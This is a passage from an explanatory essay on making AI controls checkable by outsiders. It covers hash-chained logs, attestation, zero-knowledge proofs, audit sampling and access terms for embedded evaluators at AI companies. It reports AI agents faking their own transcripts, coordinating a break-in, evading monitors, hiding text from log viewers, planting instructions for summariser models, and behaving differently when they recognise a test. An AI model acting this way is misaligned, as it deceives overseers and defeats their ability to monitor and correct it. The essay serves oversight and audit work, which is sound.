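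Ordinary customers are dependent in the same way, but to a lesser degree. A retailer can ask for a fixed version of the model, test each replacement on the retailer's own past claims before switching, and agree in the contract on who may suspend the service and with how much notice.

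## Records and tests that show outsiders whether a control worked

Suppose the retailer tells a regulator that its refund agent never pays one customer more than $1,000 in 30 days. To believe this, the regulator needs evidence that the retailer had such a rule at the time, that the gateway was running that version of the rule, that every refund went through the gateway, and that the gateway applied the rule correctly.

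| Claim | Evidence an outsider can use | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The rule existed at the time | A dated fingerprint of the rule, held outside the company | Whether the gateway used it |
| The gateway was running it | Attestation, a signed statement from the gateway's hardware about its software | Whether the agent could pay refunds by another route |
| It covered every refund | A tamper-evident log, compared with the payment processor's records | Whether the refunds followed the rule |
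| It decided correctly | Re-running the rule on the logged facts, or a zero-knowledge proof if the rule is secret | Whether the logged facts are true and the refund was deserved |

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Knight Capital, for example, had the right program, but one of its eight servers was running different code. Whether the regulator has a right to see the evidence is a separate matter.

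### Fixing the rule in advance

Some rules have to stay secret. If a tax office published how it chooses which returns to audit, tax cheats would adjust their returns. Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that anyone used it in a particular case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a solution to both problems. An organisation commits to its rule, without publishing it, before it knows whom the rule will affect, and later proves that it applied the same rule to everyone.

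The commitment works like a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The retailer adds a long random number to its file of refund rules, computes the fingerprint and publishes it, perhaps in a newspaper. If a court later asks for the rules, the retailer hands over the file and the random number, and the court repeats the calculation to check that the result matches the published fingerprint.

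The random number keeps the rule secret in the meantime. Without it, a fraudster could compute the fingerprints of rules with limits of $100, $150, $200 and so on until one matched.

If the retailer publishes a new fingerprint whenever it changes a rule, outsiders get a dated list of versions. The $500 holiday limit that nobody remembered to reverse would appear as a change in November with no further change in January.

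A dishonest retailer could publish the fingerprint of a meaningless file, or claim to have lost the random number. Kroll and colleagues note that a court would then know something was wrong but not what, and might reasonably assume the worst. The retailer could also publish several fingerprints for the same day and later reveal the file behind the most convenient one, so the regulator should accept only one rule for each period.

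### A log that reveals alterations

As Kroll and colleagues point out, a log is a file like any other, and whoever controls the computer can rewrite it. Intruders often do this to hide how they got in, so companies send important logs to a separate, restricted computer. That helps against intruders but gives outsiders little protection against a company that runs both computers.

Fingerprints can make such rewriting visible. Each new entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

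h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the entry, h<sub>i</sub> is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the previous fingerprint and the new entry are joined end to end. The last fingerprint therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 0.

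| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 7 × 0 + 150 = 150 | 150 |
| 2 | $640 | 7 × 150 + 640 = 1,690 | 690 |
| 3 | $120 | 7 × 690 + 120 = 4,950 | 950 |
| 4 | $85 | 7 × 950 + 85 = 6,735 | 735 |

That night the retailer publishes the final value, 735. A month later, a manager deletes the $640 refund because no supervisor had approved it, then recalculates the chain.

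| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | 7 × 0 + 150 = 150 | 150 |
| 2 | $120 | 7 × 150 + 120 = 1,170 | 170 |
| 3 | $85 | 7 × 170 + 85 = 1,275 | 275 |

The altered log ends in 275, so anyone who compares it with the published 735 can tell that the log has changed.

The toy function is easy to defeat. If the manager also changes the last refund from $85 to $545, the chain ends in 735 again. A standard function such as SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find an alteration that restores the original fingerprint.

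The scheme depends on someone other than the retailer holding the final value. If the retailer had the only copy, the manager could replace 735 with 275. The manager could also have deleted the entry the same day, before the retailer published anything, so a company with more at stake should publish hourly or every few minutes. Publishing the value openly also stops the retailer from keeping one log for the regulator and another for its insurer.

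A mismatch doesn't show which entry is missing or who removed it, although daily values narrow the search to a day. The chain also can't detect entries that were false when they were recorded. If the gateway recorded a $640 payment as $64, every fingerprint would still match.

### Refunds that never reached the log

An action that bypasses the logger leaves no gap in the chain. If the agent's code made the payment without going through the gateway, the log would omit it and still pass every internal check. To find the omission, the regulator has to compare the log with a record kept elsewhere.

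For refunds, the natural source is the payment processor, the company that moves the money. Each refund should have the same reference number in both sets of records.

| Processor's record | Gateway's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $150 paid | "Allow", $150 | The refund went through the gateway |
| $900 paid | No entry | The agent bypassed the gateway, or an employee paid by hand |
| No payment | "Allow", $85 | The payment failed after the gateway had approved it |
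| $640 paid | "Allow", $64 | The log is wrong, or the amount changed after the check |

The processor keeps these records for its own business, and the retailer can't edit them. The regulator should get them directly from the processor, because the retailer could edit any copy it passed on.

This comparison works because every payment involves another company. It doesn't work for store credit, which exists only in the retailer's own systems. A wrongly refused claim also produces no payment, so it won't appear in the processor's records, but the customer may have an email that shows it. When an agent only reads a customer's file, often the only other trace is in the database's own log, which the retailer also runs. The retailer can at least have a different team run that log.

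Even people with good access also find it hard to establish how complete monitoring is. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI to estimate how much of its agents' activity the monitoring covered. The estimate was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). This figure applied to the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

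### Protecting the records from the agents

AI systems, like companies and intruders, may tamper with evidence. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of their own transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing fakes.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, observes that nobody appears to have examined the internal computations of the main model involved. Doing so might have provided evidence that was harder for the agents to edit. But the methods are immature, and Henry cites Google DeepMind researchers who say most of these methods struggle with large models carrying out long, complex tasks.

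Agents currently leave plenty of evidence of misconduct, and Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR, considers current models relatively bad at hiding it from human reviewers. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

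Rein argues that companies should not rely on this continuing. They should treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure. An agent might, for example, write text that a log viewer interprets as formatting and hides from the reader, or include an instruction aimed at the model that summarises transcripts for staff.

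The logger needs the same protection as the key to the payment system. The gateway should write log entries directly from the requests it receives, and the agent should be unable to change them. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because it would not reveal an entry that the agent had falsified before the gateway computed its hash. Security staff should also regularly try to disable the logger or make it record false entries.

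Rein's case rests partly on a prediction that agents will get better at concealment. The precautions are worthwhile even if they don't, because the same measures protect the log from intruders and dishonest employees. UK AISI also considers the ability to reconstruct an incident increasingly important, because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

### What the EU requires companies to log

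The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the supplier monitor the system after it goes on sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

Among high-risk systems, the article sets minimum log contents only for those that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, one company's compliance guide, presents a similar list as though it applied to all high-risk systems.

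According to the same guide, deployers must keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, a copy outside the company or a comparison with independent records, so a supplier could apparently satisfy it with a log that the deployer's own staff can rewrite. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* raises a different objection, that many failures arise from how people and AI systems work together and leave little trace in records of inputs, outputs and tool calls. For instance, the retailer's log might show that a supervisor approved a $640 refund at 14:02, but not what information was on the screen.

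### Which software was running

Attestation addresses the problem Knight Capital had by letting an outsider check which software a server started. When the server starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software that experts have inspected. To prevent the company from reusing an old signed reply, the outsider first sends a random number, which the chip includes in its new reply.

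If Knight's servers had been able to do this, seven would have reported one fingerprint and the eighth another. In the retailer's case, an attestation could show that the gateway was running the inspected version of the policy engine. But it covers only what the chip has measured. If the engine reads its $200 limit from a database outside the measured files, somebody could change the limit to $500 without changing the fingerprint.

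Apple uses attestation on a large scale. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that nobody, including its own staff, can see what users send. The user's device enforces part of this promise by encrypting each request so that it can be read only by servers that have attested to running software on a public list.

The list is a tamper-evident log, so Apple can't remove a release from it without detection. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if an update becomes available, so a new release can handle requests for some time before outsiders can inspect it. Apple also pays researchers who find important faults. If outsiders find that a release leaked data, Apple can't deny having used it, but the leak will already have happened.

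An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacture and checks the components again when the server reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. But in the original design, Apple makes the chip, writes the software and approves each release.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension of the system to Google's data centres that spreads this trust more widely. Any component that could leak user data if compromised needs attestation from at least two independent manufacturers' hardware. One dishonest or careless manufacturer therefore could not fool a user's device alone, though Apple still approves all the software.

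Private Cloud Compute deliberately has no general-purpose logging and deletes each request after answering it, which suits its promise of privacy. Researchers can work out what the software is able to do, but nobody can later reconstruct why a particular user got a particular answer. A refund gateway has to explain individual decisions, so it needs both attestation and a log.

### Proving a decision without revealing the rule

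Suppose the retailer also has a secret rule for spotting fraud, and a rejected customer suspects that someone at the company made up a reason. Kroll and colleagues would have the retailer publish three commitments: one to the rule, one to the facts of the case and one to the decision. The retailer would also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision, without revealing any of the three. If the customer sues, a court can order the retailer to open the commitments.

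The retailer also shows that it applied one rule to all its customers by using the same commitment to the rule in every case. A proof can also show what the outcome would have been if an input had been different. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The retailer could prove the same for nationality, which a monitor watching a single run can't check. But such a proof covers only the field marked "nationality", so a rule that uses surnames or postcodes might still discriminate.

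Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. The outsider has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, and in some schemes also the people who generated the system's initial settings. The proof shows that the retailer's computation was correct, but not that the records it used were true. If the retailer commits to a false record that the customer has already received a refund, the proof will be valid but the decision will be wrong, so the outsider still needs the payment processor's records to check whether the refund was paid.

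Researchers have developed similar methods for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies them to court orders for surveillance, which must stay hidden from the people under investigation. Judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove that the actions are consistent with one another. The paper reports that the system runs efficiently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes records that an agency can't back-date, with proofs that the records comply with secret rules.

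The amount of computation a zero-knowledge proof requires depends on what the company wants to prove. A refund rule involves a few comparisons, so proving it should take little computation. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word fragment it produces. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of older work describes proofs about the training of machine-learning models. The researchers still had to reduce the computation required and extend the method beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical technique. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Proofs may well have become faster since then, but an agent can run its model dozens of times while handling one complaint. A company might therefore use zero-knowledge proofs for its policy engine and rely on attestation for the model.

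### Testing the design and testing the operation

Financial auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. SOC 2, a common report on companies that handle other people's data, comes in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether the design of the controls was suitable on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

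An auditor could test the gateway's design by submitting made-up claims. These should include claims just below and just above each limit, one for a negative amount, one with the amount left blank, and two for the same customer at the same moment. The auditor could also disconnect the database of earlier refunds to see whether the gateway then blocks payments or lets them through. An afternoon might be enough for these tests.

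Testing how the control operated takes longer. The auditor needs to know how often the gateway was out of service during the year, who suspended it and whether the agent kept paying refunds in the meantime. The auditor should also check that each day's log entries cite the version of the rules in force that day, and trace some exceptions from request to expiry.

Lowenstein, a US law firm, recommends records that link the board's approval of a use to the agent's version and settings, and then to a particular event, the alert it caused, the response, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. The firm warns that edits to an agent's prompt or permissions often change its behaviour more than a new model does. A history of model versions alone would therefore miss many important changes. Lowenstein also advises customers to test whether a governance product can export this evidence.

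Someone can deliberately build a control to pass a design test and fail in operation. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, a case Kroll and colleagues mention. AI models can do something similar without anyone programming them to. *Loss of oversight*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, reports that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, which already threatens the validity of some audits. A simple policy engine cannot do this unless someone builds it in, but the agent it controls might, and so might a monitor that is itself a language model.

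Companies' published test results often cover only part of a control. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines systems that review agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag made-up attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. If the monitors flagged 90 per cent of the attacks and the filters discarded half of those, reviewers would see only 45 per cent of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but employees may notice only obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from these figures how well either system works as a whole.

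An auditor also needs a definite claim to test. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This criticism is persuasive for statements such as "our agents are safe", but much less so for a refund limit or a sandbox without internet access, where a company can state exactly what should never happen. Auditors can start with controls like these while researchers work out how to measure the larger risks.

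### What a clean sample shows

An auditor with a complete log can use a computer to check every entry against the refund limits. The auditor needs to sample only where a person has to judge the decision, for example whether a customer's headphones were really broken.

Let *p* be the share of refunds that the agent gets wrong. A refund chosen at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* refunds chosen independently are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants to know how high *p* could be if all *n* turn out to be correct. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

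(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. For more than a few dozen checks, it is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Random checks, all correct | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | About 49,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1,000 |
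| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. At five minutes a refund, 3,000 checks take 250 hours, and even if they found no errors, there could still be a thousand wrong refunds every day. Finding one wrong refund in 300 checks raises the bound from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Small samples can easily miss a problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitors in 1.9 per cent of the coding sessions it examined. An auditor who read 59 random sessions from a system with that failure rate would have a 32 per cent chance of finding no cases. With 300 sessions, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent.

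The calculation assumes above all that the auditor samples from a complete list. Any refunds the agent paid without going through the gateway cannot appear in the sample, however large it is. The auditor therefore has to compare the list with the payment processor's records first.

The selection must also be random, and the retailer must not be able to influence it. Kroll and colleagues point out that a company running its own random selection could repeat it until it liked the result, since a computer can try millions of versions in minutes. To prevent this, the retailer should first publish the log's final fingerprint. The auditor and the retailer can then each contribute a random number, committing to it before seeing the other's, and use a public formula to turn the two numbers into a list of entries. If at least one of them chose honestly, neither can influence the sample, and anyone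 can repeat the selection.

Reviewers have to be able to recognise mistakes. If they notice only half the wrong refunds, 300 checks that find no errors are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2 per cent, rather than 1. The result also applies only to the period the sample came from, so a new model or an edited prompt requires a new sample.

Random samples are likely to miss rare but serious failures. If one refund in a million sends a very large sum to a criminal, a random sample of 3,000 refunds has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore examine every unusually large payment and sample the rest.

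Finally, the check must not change the behaviour it tests. It helps if auditors choose from past entries, because the agent acted before anyone knew which refunds they would pick. This would not help if the agent's instructions that month mentioned an audit. Supervisors may also take more care over their November approvals if they know auditors will read them, so the auditors should wait until the year is over to choose the month.

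## Access and independence for outside auditors

Outsiders can use logs, attestation and random samples to check whether a refund gateway applied its limits. These help less with a claim such as "training did not teach our model to deceive us", because no log records the facts that would settle it. To examine that claim, outsiders need to question the people who trained the model, read the training data and run experiments on the model, all of which require the company's permission. Readers of their report then have to decide how far to trust auditors who depended on the company for access.

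### Five conditions for trusting an evaluator

In September 2026 several AI companies offered to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on the terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for evaluators, such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, that would probably get more work if companies followed the letter. But the conditions also restrict evaluators, who would have to turn down other significant business from the companies they examine.

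The Forum's condition on independence also rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, and any reward that depends on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control. These rules guard against auditors softening a verdict to keep a client. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt the next year.

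The signatories want each company to embed several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them report any disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. An expert on biological weapons might not notice a security flaw in a sandbox, and a company that needs only one evaluator can pick the most lenient one.

Evaluators should also be open about their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Otherwise, when they report finding no sabotage, readers cannot tell how thoroughly they searched or whether the company chose what they saw. The Forum would let companies redact reports only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, customers' information and public safety. The redaction process should have a time limit so that a company cannot delay a report until it no longer matters. Evaluators should also be able to contact the company's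 board directly.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to enforce. The Forum mentions lawsuits and loss of funding, but a company that dislikes a report can retaliate without either by not inviting the evaluator back, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

Lastly, the Forum asks that auditors have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including to the same systems, data and rooms, and be able to speak privately with staff. This access guards against a selective view of the evidence, like the one METR received at first when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The company can still withhold customers' and other third parties' data.

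The signatories want someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these, and they offer AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, as an example. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Testing whether a model hides its intentions therefore requires more access than testing its spelling. The standard leaves the most contested point, how much access is "sufficient", to negotiation between the evaluator and a company that can refuse. The Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

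### Levels of access to a model

Black-box access lets an auditor send a model questions and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit also requires access to the model's internal workings and information about how the company built and tested it.

Casper later helped to turn this argument into a three-level scale of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and defines each level by combining the first two.

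| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
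| AL3 | White-box: also examine all internal activity and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

An auditor's level of access can make a large difference even for a simple question. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts. A tester with black-box access needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the dangerous answer is a single word, a tester with grey-box access can read its probability after one attempt. White-box access also lets the tester retrain the model to find out whether it is able to do a task it refuses.

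Time matters as much. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to build their own tests and repeat any that go wrong.

The levels are meant to clarify what the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI means by "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Signatories promise this access, but the code describes it only in phrases such as "best practice" and "the state of the art". Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 corresponds to "best practice" and AL2 to "the state of the art". On that reading, a company could call black-box access (AL1) best practice, although Casper's paper had called it insufficient two years earlier.

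Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a more urgent case for access to a model's inner workings. Apollo wrote it with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies. They are concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, now an old model, researchers deleted the passages of its written reasoning in which it speculated that it was being tested. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because that access does not allow them to edit a model's reasoning.

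Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while measurements of its internal activity indicated such awareness in 6.5 per cent. Apollo therefore asks for access to that internal activity by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness. It also asks that outsiders be able to use any method a company has for making its model treat a test as real. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

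Apollo would benefit from a parity rule, and companies ran or helped run all these experiments. The experiments are good evidence that the methods find things black-box tests miss. They don't show that companies would have hidden the results, and that possibility is the reason to have an outsider repeat the experiments. Parity is still the best of Apollo's proposals because nobody has to define sufficient access in advance. The company's own practice sets the minimum, which rises as the company's methods improve.

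### What deeper access risks and what it misses

An outsider with deep access can also leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. They add that an evaluator who visits several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire, records of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not copy them.

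Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a large amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits what its staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

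These risks justify precautions, but they are a weaker reason to refuse access altogether. A company already gives the same information to many employees, some of whom will leave for competitors.

More fundamentally, access to a model is not enough for accountability. Someone who could study every calculation inside OpenAI's research model would still not know why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, or whether a gateway was out of service last Tuesday. Those answers are in messages, meeting notes and people's memories. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas the Forum's comparison with privileged employees also covers oversight and safeguards.

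### Three arrangements from 2026

Companies and evaluators have tried several ways of working together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI agreed terms with four organisations, including Apollo.

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
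|---|---|---|---|
| When | February to March | 12 August to 29 October | Four months, agreed in November |
| Access | The most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
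| What the company may redact | Anything non-public | Anything non-public | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Payment | Companies provide METR with access and free use of models | No fee, but free use of models | OpenAI provides tools and computing power |
| Publication | No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw unannounced | METR could freely publish its main conclusions | Two reports, with a restriction on what staff say |

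In the pilot, METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could, but could not yet make one very hard to stop. METR expected this to change within months. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that METR was looking for the right kind of danger.

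The pilot limited what the public could learn about the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that it made these choices because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

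#### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, but it decides which information falls into those categories.

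Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who report their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture, a large consultancy, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to businesses. If its business from that partnership is significant, Accenture fails the Forum's test of independence, even if its evaluators are honest.

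The most informative result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

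An outside auditor who can read a company's private report can judge how well the public version informs readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". This was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

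METR also partly disagreed with Anthropic in its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that judges alone whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to decide that it has not.

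Readers cannot check much of METR's work. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that outsiders could verify less of METR's work as a result, but defended the redactions on the ground of commercial sensitivity. That argument is reasonable for a method of training models faster. It is also convenient, because a company can call almost any detail of its research commercially sensitive, and here Anthropic itself decided whether the argument justified the redactions.

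According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic cancelled this check while METR was still working and had not reached any conclusion. Employees with a duty to investigate would not normally have to drop a question partway through because the department under investigation no longer wanted it examined.

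We know about the redactions and the cancelled check only because METR could disclose them. On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessment, including the transparency terms it applied at Anthropic. Under these terms, METR can disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing information. For the November report, it also listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on the pilot, where the evaluators decided for themselves whether to tell readers about a redaction.

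#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It presented the agreements as part of the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

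Under a project-specific agreement, the evaluator and the company choose the question in advance, and the evaluator sees the material relevant to it. Someone with an employee's access can find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. For example, OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' message board in May, weeks before anyone was investigating a break-in.

METR's part of the arrangement shows the value and limits of giving an auditor a fixed question. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It can run saved versions of the model from different stages of training, read transcripts and inspect the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those bounds, but it cannot follow a suspicion into another run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a further test of its monitors, along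 the lines of a proposal METR published in October.

Apollo has accepted an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it could also keep out the most useful evidence, since an engineer's memory of a decision may be the only record of it.

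Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to hold OpenAI to account. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

All these arrangements rely on employees being willing to speak openly, and three dismissals at OpenAI in October may have made them less willing. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

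The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

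Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can believe that an evaluator needs a document that company policy forbids sharing. Whichever account is right, other employees who are unsure which answers could get them fired will tell evaluators less.

The Forum's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. California's SB 53 protects employees only if they report dangers to certain recipients, which do not include outside evaluators. A company could reduce employees' uncertainty by publishing, before an evaluation begins, what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake in following those rules.

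### Whether embedded evaluators can do what people expect of them

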